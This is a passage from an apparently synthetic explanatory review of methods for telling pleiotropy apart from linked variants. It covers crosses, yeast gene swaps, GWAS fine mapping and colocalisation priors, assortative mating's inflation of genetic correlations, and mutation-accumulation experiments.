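The squared correlation between the effects on the two traits is 1 if they share the locus and 0.37 if they do not. In real data, sampling error lowers the squared correlation even when there is only one locus. Researchers therefore calculate the smallest value that a shared locus would produce, given the number of animals and the variation in each trait. They then multiply this value by a factor that allows for chance and reject a shared locus if the observed value is below the product, as *Genome wide association analysis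 on semen volume and milk yield* describes.

In simulations, the CLIP test detected closely linked loci 68 per cent of the time on average, against 43 per cent for a comparison of confidence intervals. Both methods had a false-positive rate of 4 per cent. *Deciphering mechanisms underlying the genetic variation of general production and liver quality* reports using CLIP on 66 QTLs in ducks, each of which seemed to affect both the level of a protein and a trait such as body weight. The calculation converged for 37 of them but failed for the other 29, mainly because some of the traits varied too little.

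### Crossing for more generations

Better statistics cannot make up for a lack of crossovers. Darvasi and Soller (1995), in *Advanced Intercross Lines, an Experimental Population for Fine Genetic Mapping*, proposed producing more of them with an advanced intercross line. The line begins like an ordinary F2, but the researcher mates the animals at random for several more generations before mapping anything. Crossovers accumulate, and the pieces of chromosome from each original strain get shorter. Darvasi and Soller calculated that an interval of 20 centimorgans in the F2 would shrink to 4 centimorgans by the tenth generation (F10).

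The factor of five comes from counting crossovers. In F1 mice, each pair of chromosomes has one copy from each strain, so every crossover joins DNA from different strains. In later generations, about half of all crossovers happen where both copies come from the same strain, so they leave the DNA sequence unchanged. Eight more generations therefore add four times as many useful crossovers as the F1 supplied, for a total of five times as many.

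By the same count, mapping resolution should improve eightfold by the F16. *The current and future perspective of ChickenGTEx project* describes how researchers crossed two kinds of chicken and maintained the cross by random mating for 17 years. The average QTL interval shrank from 1.77 million DNA bases in the F2 to 238,000 in the F16, about a 7.4-fold improvement.

These lines must be large enough to keep drift weak. Darvasi and Soller recommended an effective size of at least 100 in every generation. In *Quantitative trait and transcriptome analysis of genetic complexity underpinning cardiac interatrial septation*, researchers kept 48 pairs of mice for 12 generations after the F2 and bred from exactly one son and one daughter of each pair. Each pair therefore contributed equally to the next generation, which reduces drift.

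Even a narrow interval usually contains several genes. *Identifying genes for neurobehavioural traits in rodents* cites a seventh-generation intercross of rats that narrowed three QTLs to 1.3, 3 and 5.5 million bases. At the gene density Flint gives for mice, those intervals would contain about 13, 30 and 55 genes. Uleberg and Meuwissen (2011) point out in *The complete linkage disequilibrium test* that a variant that always occurs together with the causal one will fit the data equally well, however many animals a researcher maps. The researcher then has to change the DNA to tell the two variants apart.

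### Swapping genes in yeast

In *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping*, Geiler-Samerotte, Li and colleagues (2020) combined mapping with gene swaps in budding yeast. They used 374 strains from a cross between a yeast from a wine barrel and one from soil near an oak tree. They photographed about 800 cells of each strain and measured 167 features, such as cell size, the angle of the bud (the outgrowth that becomes a new cell) and the distance from the nucleus to the bud's neck.

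With 225 markers, Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues found 41 QTLs, 36 of which affected more than one feature. The median number of features affected by a QTL was 5, and the most was 73. After a stricter correction for the number of features tested, 26 QTLs remained, 20 of which affected more than one feature. The researchers gave such counts little weight. A lenient threshold produces false effects and a strict one misses real ones, so the apparent extent of pleiotropy depends partly on the threshold.

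They treated QTLs on the same chromosome as separate if they were more than 5 centimorgans apart, except in crowded regions without a clear break. That distance contains about eight genes on average in yeast, compared with about 100 in mice. But the widest QTL covered 17 centimorgans, and even among eight genes, different ones could affect different features.

Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues therefore chose a candidate gene in each of four QTLs with many effects. Earlier work had shown that deleting these genes changed the shape of the cell, and the wine and oak versions of their proteins differed in at least one amino acid. To swap a gene, they replaced it in one parent with a marker gene, then replaced the marker with the other parent's version. This produces a wine yeast with a single oak gene, or an oak yeast with a single wine gene. If the gene contributes to the difference between the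 parents, the altered yeast should become more like the other parent.

| Gene | Chromosome | Features affected by the QTL | Result of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOF1 | 13 | 73 | Both versions had strong effects on many features |
| PXL1 | 11 | 30 | Many features changed, but only the oak version had a strong effect |
| RAS1 | 15 | 64 | Little effect on most features |
| GPA1 | 8 | 57 | The swap could not be made |

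HOF1 and PXL1 thus each affect many features. This is not surprising for HOF1, whose protein helps organise the cell's internal cables and divide the cell in two. The QTL on chromosome 15 remains unexplained, because the cause could be a different gene or several. Another cross provides evidence for GPA1, since researchers had traced a QTL in the same place to a change in a single DNA base.

A swap replaces a gene's whole coding sequence and up to 1,000 bases of neighbouring DNA. If the two versions of HOF1 differ at several bases, one difference might affect the shape of the cell and another the nucleus, so the swaps show that the gene is pleiotropic, but not that any single mutation in it is.

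### What identical cells reveal

Even when a single mutation affects two traits, the pleiotropy may be vertical, meaning that one effect causes the other. Some variants of the gene for apolipoprotein B raise both LDL cholesterol and the risk of heart disease. High LDL cholesterol promotes heart disease, so anything else that raised LDL cholesterol would also raise the risk. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues also call pleiotropy vertical when both traits depend on some shared factor.

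Researchers usually classify pleiotropy as vertical or horizontal based on what they know about the traits, so the classification can change as they learn more. One mutation makes tomatoes ripen evenly but taste worse. This looked like horizontal pleiotropy until researchers discovered that the mutation impairs the development of chloroplasts, which both colour and sugar content depend on.

Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues replaced this judgement with a measurement. The cells of one yeast strain are clones, so the differences between them are not genetic. If the larger cells in a clone also have larger nuclei, something other than genetic variation connects the two traits, and a mutation that changes one should change the other. They called the correlation between two traits across cells of the same strain r_W (within) and their correlation across strain averages r_B (between). If all the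 pleiotropy is vertical, r_B should equal r_W. If r_B is larger, genetic differences have added to the correlation, which suggests horizontal pleiotropy.

Of 5,645 pairs of traits, 74 per cent were only weakly connected, with an r_W below 0.2. The more strongly connected pairs were more likely to share QTLs, as expected under vertical pleiotropy. Among pairs with an r_W above 0.2, 75 per cent had at least one QTL in common, compared with 36 per cent of the others.

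The data also showed signs of horizontal pleiotropy. r_B was significantly larger than r_W in 1,389 pairs, or 25 per cent of the total, and in 43 per cent of the pairs that shared a QTL. However, separate loci that are close together would also raise r_B, because most strains inherit neighbouring loci from the same parent. A comparison with clones can therefore show that genetic variation strengthens a correlation, but not that the same variant affects both traits.

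r_W might also have been too low for some reason unrelated to genes. When Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues randomly assigned cells to imaginary strains, r_B and r_W never differed significantly, so measurement error did not cause the differences. Allowing for curved relationships between traits removed fewer than 5 per cent of them.

Cell division mattered more. In cells with small buds, the correlation between cell size and the width of the bud's neck was 0.40 between strains (r_B) but only 0.15 within them (r_W). The two traits must be somewhat related, because a neck cannot be wider than its cell. But every neck starts out narrow, even on a large cell, so mixing cells at different stages of division hides the relationship. When Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues compared only cells at similar stages, r_W rose towards r_B.

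Sorting did not raise r_W at any stage for 689 of the 1,389 pairs, and for another 193 it closed at most 5 per cent of the gap. Together these are about 16 per cent of all pairs. As an estimate of how often genetic variation strengthens a correlation, 16 per cent is more cautious than 25 per cent, but it may still be too high, because cells at the same stage vary less, which tends to lower correlations and could hide a real connection.

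### When linked variants can explain the result

To find out which QTLs were responsible for the higher values of r_B, Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues split the strains by which parent's allele they had at the marker nearest each QTL. The QTL no longer varies within each group, so it cannot create differences between strains there. After this split, r_B tended to fall for pairs of traits that the QTL affected, but not for other pairs. The falls were modest, and the largest average fall for any QTL was 0.07, for one on chromosome 15.

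In about 60 per cent of cases, r_B fell in both groups. This happens when, for example, strains with the oak allele tend to have high values of both traits and strains with the wine allele low values of both, which makes the correlation stronger across all strains than within either group. A single pleiotropic variant would have this effect, but so would two neighbouring variants that each affect one trait, because nearly every strain inherits both from the same parent.

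In the other 40 per cent, r_B fell in only one group. For instance, bud shape and nucleus position correlated strongly among strains with the oak allele of a QTL on chromosome 8, but only weakly among strains with the wine allele. Two linked variants that each affect one trait cannot explain the strong correlation, because all strains in the oak group have the same alleles at both. The differences among those strains must come from other loci, and the oak allele must somehow make a change in one trait more likely to affect the other. Several linked variants could still cause this effect, but they would have to act on the relationship between the traits and not on each trait separately.

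This reasoning is sound, but the figure of 40 per cent is less certain. If the alleles divide the strains evenly, each group has about 187 strains, and a correlation of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.06. Even a random split would often lower the correlation in one half and raise it in the other.

### Mutations and drugs that change correlations

New mutations can also alter the relationship between traits. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues examined 94 yeast lines that had accumulated an average of four single-base mutations each, in populations so small that selection could remove few of them. They calculated the correlations between traits across more than 1,000 cloned cells of each line. For most of the 3,731 pairs of traits, the lines differed little from one another or from their common ancestor, but a few lines had correlations more than four standard deviations from the average.

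The 94 lines and 3,731 pairs give about 350,000 correlations. If these followed a normal distribution, chance alone would put about 20 of them that far from the average, so an isolated outlier is weak evidence. Two lines in which many correlations had shifted are better evidence, although many of the traits overlap.

Correlations also depended on the environment. Geldanamycin, a drug that blocks a protein involved in folding other proteins, changed the correlations among cloned cells, and higher doses changed them more. Two traits can therefore be connected in one environment and nearly independent in another, so the environment may determine whether a mutation's effects on them count as vertical or horizontal pleiotropy.

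Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues note that the distinction matters little to breeders, because both kinds of pleiotropy can obstruct selection. Their results matter more for treatments that rely on a correlation between traits. Some researchers hope to fight infections and cancers with pairs of drugs chosen so that cells evolving resistance to one become vulnerable to the other. If a single mutation can break that correlation, some cells may become resistant to both.

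## Fine mapping and colocalisation in human data

Geneticists cannot arrange crosses between people, but recombination has shuffled human chromosomes for thousands of generations. Each person carries short pieces of chromosome from many ancestors, so a study of unrelated people can locate a variant far more precisely than an F2 cross can. Variants within the same piece still tend to occur together, so two traits that map there may depend on the same variant or on two neighbouring ones.

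### How an association study works

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) measures a trait in thousands of people and tests variants across the genome one at a time. For each variant, the researcher fits a straight line relating the number of copies of an allele a person has (0, 1 or 2) to the trait. The slope divided by its standard error is the Z score. With millions of tests, chance produces some large Z scores, so researchers usually require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a Z score of about 5.5.

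Most of the variants that pass this threshold do not affect the trait. Fernandes, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *How Well Can Multivariate and Univariate GWAS Distinguish Between True and Spurious Pleiotropy* that most markers in a GWAS are only in linkage disequilibrium with a causal variant. Let r be the correlation between the alleles at two variants, which is D rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the causal variant has an expected Z score of 6 and a neighbour has an r² of 0.9 with it, the neighbour's expected Z score is 6r, or about 5.7. Both expected scores pass the threshold, and sampling error can easily give the neighbour the higher observed score.

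The same marker may therefore be significant for two traits because of one causal variant or two. In Fernandes and colleagues' simulations of maize and soybean, analysing both traits in a single GWAS could not distinguish a pleiotropic variant from two associated ones.

### From a signal to a credible set

Fine mapping asks which variant in a region is responsible for a signal. The researcher first calculates a Bayes factor for each variant, which is how many times more probable the data are if the variant affects the trait than if it does not. A common approximation needs only the Z score and two variances:

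Bayes factor = √(1 − s) × exp(sZ²/2), where s = W/(V + W).

V is the variance of the estimated effect due to sampling error, and W is the variance of the researcher's prior distribution for the true effect.

If the region contains exactly one causal variant, and each variant is equally likely beforehand to be causal, then a variant's posterior probability is its Bayes factor divided by the sum of the Bayes factors in the region. For three variants with Bayes factors of 1,000, 800 and 1, the posterior probabilities are 55.5, 44.4 and 0.06 per cent. To form a 95 per cent credible set, the researcher adds variants in decreasing order of probability until the total exceeds 95 per cent, which in this example takes the first two. *GWAS meta-analysis of psoriasis identifies new susceptibility alleles* describes building sets this way for each independent signal.

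The 95 per cent figure holds only if the causal variant is among those tested. If it is missing, its closest neighbours take its place. *Combining functional annotation and multi-trait fine-mapping methods improves fine-mapping resolution* therefore defines a variant's posterior as the probability that it is causal or needed to tag the causal variant.

Larger samples shrink credible sets because Z² grows in proportion to sample size. For a causal variant and one neighbour, the expected natural logarithm of the ratio of their Bayes factors is about Z²(1 − r²)/2. With a Z score of 6 and an r² of 0.9, this is 1.8, so the causal variant's Bayes factor is typically about 6 times its neighbour's. Its posterior probability is then 86 per cent, and both variants stay in the set. Doubling the sample raises the ratio to about 37 and the probability to 97 per cent, so the neighbour drops out. If r²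 is 1, a larger sample cannot separate the two variants.

Data from people of a different ancestry can help with that problem, because two variants that almost always occur together in one population may often occur apart in another. If r² between them is only 0.5 in the second population, and the causal variant has a Z score of 6 there, the likelihood ratio favouring it over the other variant is about 8,000.

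The mix of ancestries also affects how much information a study provides about the causal variant. Shen, Dupuis and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-ancestry colocalization approaches*, simulated studies of 100,000 people of European and African ancestry. In one region, the causal allele had a frequency of 0.05 in the European group and 0.25 in the African group. Credible sets were larger when 80 per cent of the participants were European than when the groups were equal. An allele with frequency p provides information in proportion to 2p(1 − p), so each African participant provided about four times as much information as each European one. The 80/20 sample therefore provided about 36 per cent less information than an even sample of the same size. In 36 of 100 simulations with the 80/20 sample, results from a method called SuSiEx were too uncertain to produce a credible set for both traits.

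### Five hypotheses about two traits

Colocalisation asks whether the signals for two traits in the same region come from the same causal variant. The researcher does not need to know which variant it is. Giambartolomei, Vukcevic and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Test for Colocalisation between Pairs of Genetic Association Studies*, introduced the widely used method COLOC, which compares five hypotheses:

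- H0: no variant in the region affects either trait.
- H1: one variant affects trait 1, and none affects trait 2.
- H2: one variant affects trait 2, and none affects trait 1.
- H3: one variant affects trait 1, and a different one affects trait 2.
- H4: one variant affects both traits.

The method requires three prior probabilities for each variant: p1 that it affects only trait 1, p2 that it affects only trait 2, and p12 that it affects both. Let B1(i) and B2(i) be the Bayes factors of variant i for the two traits. If the two studies share no participants, the Bayes factor for a pair of variants is the product of their Bayes factors. Each hypothesis's weight relative to H0 is the sum of prior times Bayes factor over all the possibilities it allows, and its posterior probability is its weight divided by the total for all hypotheses.

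The table applies this to the three variants above, assuming Bayes factors of 1,000, 800 and 1 for each trait and p1 = p2 = 10⁻⁴.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Value | Posterior if p12 = 10⁻⁵ | Posterior if p12 = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0 | 1 | 1 | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| H1 | p1 Σ B1(i) | 0.18 | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| H2 | p2 Σ B2(i) | 0.18 | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| H3 | p1 p2 Σ B1(i)B2(j), i ≠ j | 0.016 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
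| H4 | p12 Σ B1(i)B2(i) | 16.4 or 1.64 | 92.3% | 54.4% |

The 2013 preprint of the COLOC paper uses a p12 of 10⁻⁶ in its main analysis, which assumes that about 1 in 100 variants that affect one trait also affect the other. It also tries 10⁻⁵, which later became the software's default. In this example, most of the probability that H4 loses under the 10⁻⁶ prior goes to H0. A Bayes factor of 1,000 is modest when only 1 variant in 10,000 is expected to affect a trait, so the signals might not be real. A low posterior for H4 is therefore evidence of separate variants only if the posterior for H3 is high.

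Giambartolomei and colleagues applied COLOC to data on blood lipids in more than 100,000 people and gene activity in 966 liver samples. Earlier work had reported 38 matches between variants associated with lipids and variants associated with the activity of nearby genes, and COLOC supported 26 of them. It gave a 99 per cent probability that separate variants affect LDL cholesterol and the activity of the gene *FRK*. The analysis also found 14 new matches, including one between *SDC1* and total cholesterol, with an 82 per cent probability of a shared variant.

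A shared variant does not show that a gene's activity affects the lipid. One variant near *SORT1* seems to change the activity of several genes, so all of them colocalise with cholesterol, although probably only one affects it. The pleiotropy is vertical for that gene and horizontal for the others, and COLOC cannot distinguish the two.

### When the prior decides

The three-variant example seems to give strong evidence against separate variants, since H4 is about 1,000 times as probable as H3 under the more generous prior. But almost all of that comes from the prior. Ignoring the third variant, there are four possibilities:

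| | Variant 1 affects trait 2 | Variant 2 affects trait 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Variant 1 affects trait 1** | 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 | 1,000 × 800 = 800,000 |
| **Variant 2 affects trait 1** | 800 × 1,000 = 800,000 | 800 × 800 = 640,000 |

The two possibilities with a shared variant add up to 1.64 million, and the two with separate variants to 1.60 million. So the data favour a shared variant by a factor of only 1.02, while the prior favours it by a factor of p12/(p1 p2), which is 1,000 if p12 is 10⁻⁵.

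Stronger signals do not help if the two variants remain equally hard to separate. If every Bayes factor were a million times larger, both traits would undoubtedly have a causal variant in the region, but the factor of 1.02 would not change. The posterior for a shared variant would be 99.9 per cent with a p12 of 10⁻⁵, 99.0 per cent with 10⁻⁶, and 51 per cent with 10⁻⁸, the value at which a variant that affects one trait is no more likely than any other to affect the second.

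Real regions can contain many more inseparable variants. Near the gene *ANGPTL3*, Giambartolomei and colleagues found 98 variants strongly associated with both LDL cholesterol and the gene's activity in the liver. The probability of a shared variant was 91 per cent under the generous prior and 49 per cent under the strict one. If all 98 variants fitted both traits equally well, there would be 98 ways to share a variant and 98 × 97 ways to have separate ones, and the probability of a shared variant would be 91 per cent under the generous prior and 51 per cent under the strict one. These values almost exactly match the published ones, so the data did almost nothing to distinguish a shared variant from separate ones.

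Wallace (2020), in *Eliciting priors and relaxing the single causal variant assumption in colocalisation analyses*, points out that the prior odds also depend on how many variants the region contains. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of variants, while the number of possible shared variants grows linearly. With a p12 of 10⁻⁵, separate variants and a shared variant are equally likely a priori in a region of about 1,000 variants, and a shared variant is more likely in any smaller region. With a p12 of 10⁻⁶, they are equally likely at about 100 variants.

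Of 25 applied papers that Wallace examined, 22 used the software's default priors for many different traits. Wallace's simulations suggested that the default p12 was too high, especially for small samples, and that 5 × 10⁻⁶ was a safer choice. In the three-variant example, this value would give a posterior of 86 per cent. A later *Correction* (Wallace, 2026) repeats the recommendation but adds that no single value is likely to capture all prior knowledge. Researchers can recalculate the posteriors for a range of priors in seconds, because the Bayes factors stay the same.

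Better prior information may also help. Pullin and Wallace (2025), in *Variant-specific priors clarify colocalisation analysis*, gave variants different priors based on six sources of information. The most useful source was the typical distance between the start of a gene and the variants that affect its activity. These priors improved performance in simulations and in tests on genes whose activity and protein level should share a variant.

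### The HEIDI test

HEIDI (heterogeneity in dependent instruments) needs no prior probability that the two traits share a causal variant. Like the CLIP test, it relies on a shared variant making the markers' apparent effects on the two traits proportional. The effect on trait 2 divided by the effect on trait 1 should then be the same at every marker, and HEIDI tests whether these ratios differ by more than sampling error would explain. In the five-marker example used for the CLIP test, the ratio is 0.5 at every marker if the traits share a locus, but rises from 0.08 at marker 1 to 3 at marker 5 if they do not.

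*A more accurate method for colocalisation analysis allowing for multiple causal variants* (Wallace, 2021) explains that the null hypothesis is a shared variant, so a study too small to detect differences will fail to reject it. Two causal variants that nearly always occur together will also pass as a shared variant, because their ratios hardly differ. COLOC would at least reveal that a study is too small, because such a study leaves much of the probability on H0, H1 and H2.

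If a region contains several causal variants, HEIDI assumes that they all affect both traits in the same proportion, so it may reject sharing because of one extra variant that affects only one trait. Giambartolomei and colleagues simulated regions with one shared variant and another that affected only gene activity, and found that an earlier proportionality test tended to reject sharing. COLOC gave a probability above 90 per cent to a shared variant in nearly half of the simulations, and to separate variants in about a quarter. A rejection therefore means that the traits do not share all their variants, while a high posterior for H4 means that they probably share at least one.

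### Regions with several causal variants

The gene *SYPL2* shows why this difference matters. COLOC gave a probability above 99 per cent that the strongest signal for its activity in the liver and the signal for LDL cholesterol come from separate variants. When Giambartolomei and colleagues adjusted for the strongest variant, a second signal for the gene's activity appeared, and it colocalised with the LDL cholesterol signal with a probability of 99 per cent.

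Adjusting for one variant at a time can also mislead. Wallace (2021) simulated a region in which variant A affected both traits and variant B affected only trait 2, slightly more strongly than A did. COLOC reported a shared variant for the unadjusted signals, because A contributed to both, and reported one again after adjustment for B. Trait 1's only causal variant therefore appeared to be shared with two different signals for trait 2.

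The Sum of Single Effects method (SuSiE) avoids this by estimating all the signals together. It treats the region's effect on a trait as the sum of several effects, each due to one unknown variant. For each effect, it calculates the probability that each variant is the cause. COLOC then compares every signal for trait 1 with every signal for trait 2. In Wallace's example, this correctly gave a probability of a shared variant above 90 per cent for one pair of signals and below 0.01 per cent for the other. SuSiE sometimes finds no credible set when signals are weak, so Wallace recommends using ordinary COLOC in those cases.

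Another method, eCAVIAR, multiplies each variant's posterior probability for one trait by its posterior probability for the other. In the three-variant example, the products sum to 0.555² + 0.444², or about 51 per cent, the same as COLOC gives when the signals are strong and its prior does not favour sharing. With 98 equally probable variants, the sum would be about 1 per cent, however strong the signals were.

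This explains a large disagreement in Shen and colleagues' comparison. They simulated 48 regions where one variant affected both traits. Methods based on COLOC gave median probabilities of sharing near 100 per cent in every region. Methods based on eCAVIAR gave medians below 50 per cent in 33 regions when the sample had equal numbers of European and African participants, and in 37 when the mix was 80/20. The methods ranked the true variant about equally well but differed in how strongly they favoured shared variants. Since all 48 regions had a shared variant, the methods that favoured sharing more strongly were bound to look better.

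Li, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *High-definition likelihood inference of genetic colocalization reveals protein biomarkers*, define colocalisation as a nonzero genetic correlation within a region and introduce a test for it called HDL-C. Their comparison of methods depends on this definition, because it scores each method on how well it ranks regions with a real correlation above those without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 10 per cent of a region's variants were causal, HDL-C scored 0.92 to 0.98, COLOC 0.70 to 0.93 and SuSiE 0.65 to 0.73. With only one causal variant, COLOC scored highest.

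But two traits can share causal variants in a region even when their local genetic correlation is zero. Li and colleagues simulated such regions by drawing each causal variant's effects on the two traits from a joint normal distribution with zero correlation, and counted these regions as not colocalised. The simulations therefore tested whether HDL-C can detect effects that tend to agree in size and direction, but could not show whether it can distinguish a shared variant from two neighbouring ones.

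With many traits, testing every pair separately becomes unwieldy. *Integrative multi-omics QTL colocalization maps regulatory architecture in aging human brain* introduces ColocBoost, which analyses all the traits together. It outperformed COLOC and two other methods in simulations of 2 to 50 traits per gene, with up to five causal variants per trait. Its developers designed these simulations themselves, as Li and colleagues did theirs.

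### What LD score regression measures

Many studies of human traits report a genetic correlation for the whole genome and make no attempt to find individual variants. The usual method is LD score regression. A variant's LD score is the sum of its r² with all the variants around it, including itself. A variant with a high score has more neighbours that might be causal, so on average it has a larger Z². If alleles that raise trait 1 also tend to raise trait 2, the product of its two Z scores should be larger as well:

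Expected Z₁Z₂ = (√(N₁N₂) × G/M) × LD score + constant.

N₁ and N₂ are the two sample sizes, M is the number of variants and G is the genetic covariance. The slope gives G, and the constant accounts for people who took part in both studies.

The genetic correlation is one number for the whole genome, so it cannot show which variants the traits share. It is also close to zero if shared variants have effects in opposite directions as often as in the same direction, as seems to be largely the case for schizophrenia and educational attainment. A correlation for a single region narrows down the location, but effects can still cancel, and one shared variant still produces nearly the same Z scores as two neighbouring variants that each affect one trait and are in very strong linkage disequilibrium.

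A high genetic correlation does not prove that two traits share variants either. Border and colleagues distinguish between two quantities that are both called genetic correlation. The effect correlation compares each variant's effects on the two traits, and is nonzero only if some variants affect both. The score correlation compares people's total genetic values for the two traits. It is the genetic correlation in the covariance formula, and it includes linkage disequilibrium. The standard model treats the two as equal, so researchers often take the output of LD score regression as evidence of pleiotropy.

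### How assortative mating inflates the estimates

Assortative mating across traits makes the two quantities diverge. In Border and colleagues' simulations of traits with uncorrelated effects, the score correlation was 0.11 after one generation, but the LD score regression estimate was 0.21. When the true effect correlation was 0.25, the estimate reached 0.62 after three generations.

The estimates exceed even the score correlation because a GWAS tests one variant at a time. Assortative mating makes every allele that raises trait 1 slightly more common in people who carry alleles that raise trait 2, even if these are on other chromosomes. A variant that affects only trait 2 therefore appears to have a small effect on trait 1. Border and colleagues found that these false effects are weaker than real ones, but that all of them would become significant in a large enough sample. Colocalisation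 does little to rule them out, because the false signal for trait 1 would peak at the same variant as the real signal for trait 2 and would look like pleiotropy.

Border and colleagues projected the genetic correlations that assortative mating would produce between traits with no shared genes. On average, the projected correlations were about 25 per cent of the published estimates for 132 pairs of traits in British data, and 29 per cent for pairs of six psychiatric disorders. The genetic correlation between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder was far too high for assortative mating to explain.

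The projections depend on accurate correlations between partners. *Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health* supports the idea that people choose partners across traits. The median correlation between partners was almost as high for different mental health conditions (0.13) as for the same one (0.14). But correlations for the same condition were higher in established couples. If partners become more alike over time, data on established couples overstate how similar they were when they met.

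Genetic data provide a more direct test of whether people mate at random. If they do, the number of alleles that raise trait 1 on a person's odd-numbered chromosomes should not predict the number that raise trait 2 on the even-numbered ones. Border and colleagues found such correlations between chromosomes, and the trait correlations between partners accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in them.

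*A General Approach to Adjusting Genetic Studies for Assortative Mating* later confirmed mathematically that the inflation does not depend on the number of causal variants or on whether they are pleiotropic, but refuted some of the other conjectures based on simulations.

Family data can remove most of the inflation. A child inherits one of each parent's two alleles at random, so comparing children's genotypes with those their parents could have passed on removes associations with alleles on other chromosomes and the effects of many differences in upbringing. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2025) combined such data from 17 groups of participants. Genetic correlations from family data differed significantly from the ordinary estimates for 22 pairs of traits. The genetic correlation between educational attainment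 and body mass index fell from −0.288 to −0.068, which is not significantly different from zero.

Tan and colleagues interpret their results as support for Border and colleagues' hypothesis. Correlations between partners accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in ordinary genetic correlations but only 15 per cent of the variation in those from family data. Shared genes would leave some relationship between partner correlations and genetic correlations even in family data. But partner correlations accounted for only 6.5 per cent of the variation in the differences between the two kinds of estimate. Parents' influence on their children and differences in ancestry within the population probably explain some of the rest. Many genetic correlations barely differed between the two kinds of estimate, including most of those with body mass index.

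Family data do not separate variants that lie close together on a chromosome, because a child usually inherits them together. Testing whether two traits share a variant therefore still requires colocalisation, but the corrected correlations can improve its priors. Wallace (2020) showed that p12 must be at least the absolute genetic correlation times the typical share of variants that affect each trait, provided that shared variants have similar effects and frequencies to the others. If that share is 1 in 10,000, the ordinary correlation between educational attainment and body mass index gives a minimum p12 of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, nearly three times COLOC's default, while the family estimate gives a minimum of 0.7 × 10⁻⁵.

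## Mutation-accumulation experiments

Crosses and association studies use existing variants, and neighbouring variants may have been inherited together for thousands of years. A mutation-accumulation experiment avoids that history by breeding many separate lines from one inbred ancestor. The researcher keeps each line so small that selection hardly acts, and after many generations measures the same traits in every line. Because the lines began with the same alleles at every locus, any correlation between traits across the lines has to come from new mutations rather than old associations between alleles.

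### How the lines diverge

*Uneven Distribution of Mutational Variance Across the Transcriptome of Drosophila serrata* (Hine, Runcie and colleagues, 2018) analysed an experiment in which researchers founded 100 lines of fruit flies from a single inbred line. In each line, one brother and one sister became the parents of the next generation. A new mutation starts in one of the pair's four copies of a locus. Within a few generations, chance usually either removes it or spreads it to all four copies, so that the whole line carries it. With only two parents, chance outweighs small differences in survival, so only very harmful mutations reliably disappear. After 27 generations, 41 lines survived.

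Organisms that reproduce alone allow an even tighter bottleneck. In *The Rate and Effects of Spontaneous Mutation on Fitness Traits*, Hall, Fox and colleagues (2013) bred 90 lines of a soil amoeba and restarted each from a single cell every 48 hours, 70 times over about 1,000 cell generations.

The mutational correlation is the correlation between the effects of new mutations on two traits. Researchers estimate it from how the traits vary together across lines, measuring each line repeatedly to separate genetic differences from noise.

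### When a line carries several mutations

Each line accumulates more than one mutation, so two traits may change in the same line because of two different mutations. Let N be the number of mutations in a line, and let a and b be one mutation's effects on traits X and Y. Suppose that effects add up, that each mutation's pair of effects is independent of the other mutations' effects, and that N does not depend on the effects. The change in X is then the sum of N values of a, and the change in Y is the sum of N values of b.

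Multiplying the two sums gives N² products. In N of them, a and b belong to the same mutation, and the average product is E[ab], where E stands for an average. In the other N(N − 1), they belong to different mutations, and the average is E[a]E[b]. Therefore

E[XY] = E[N]E[ab] + (E[N²] − E[N])E[a]E[b].

The covariance is E[XY] minus E[X]E[Y], and E[X]E[Y] equals E[N]²E[a]E[b]. Since E[N²] − E[N]² is the variance of N,

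Cov(X,Y) = E[N]E[ab] + (Var N − E[N])E[a]E[b].

The first term is the contribution of pleiotropy, because ab is zero for any mutation that affects only one of the traits. The second term depends on how unevenly the mutations are distributed among the lines. If mutations occur independently and at the same rate in every line, N follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the second term is zero.

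Suppose that lines have ten mutations on average, and that each mutation lowers either X or Y by 1 unit, with equal probability, but never both. There is no pleiotropy, so E[ab] is zero, while E[a] and E[b] are both −0.5. The same formula gives the variance of each trait if a and b are both taken to be the effect on that trait.

| Variance of N | Covariance | Variance of each trait | Correlation |
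|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (every line has exactly ten) | −2.5 | 2.5 | −1 |
| 10 (Poisson) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 30 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the lines differ in how many mutations they have, and those with more are worse in both traits. This could happen if an early mutation damaged DNA repair in some lines. It is another form of linkage disequilibrium, because a line with a mutation at one locus is more likely than average to have one at another.

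The false correlation disappears if mutations raise at least one of the traits as often and as much as they lower it, because E[a] or E[b] is then zero. In *Properties of Spontaneous Mutational Variance and Covariance for Wing Size and Shape*, Houle and Fierst (2012) compared the wings of fly mutation lines with those of controls after 73 generations and found no consistent shift, so unequal loads should matter little for wing traits. Unequal loads matter more for survival and fertility, which most mutations harm.

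### Survival and fertility

In *The Effects of Spontaneous Mutation on Quantitative Traits* (1994), Houle, Hughes and colleagues accumulated mutations on 200 copies of one fruit fly chromosome, which holds about 40 per cent of the genome. They kept each copy paired with a partner chromosome of a different kind, so selection could not act on recessive mutations. At generations 33 and 44 they bred flies carrying two identical copies of the chromosome from about 40 of the lines, then measured egg-laying, lifespan, overall fitness and the number of offspring that reached the pupal stage.

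Every mutational correlation among these traits was positive, and the average was 0.68. Houle and colleagues concluded that most new mutations harm all the components of fitness. In the example above, unequal loads alone could produce a correlation of 0.68 only if the variance of N were more than five times its mean. The variance would have to be higher still if mutations varied in size or often affected neither trait. Pleiotropy is therefore the more plausible main cause, although unequal loads may have contributed.

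Contaminated lines could also produce false correlations, because a foreign chromosome differs from the ancestor at many loci at once. Houle and colleagues had to abandon their control population after it picked up another chromosome, which they suspected came from one of the mutation lines. Genetic markers showed no contamination in the 12 lines checked, and no line performed suspiciously well.

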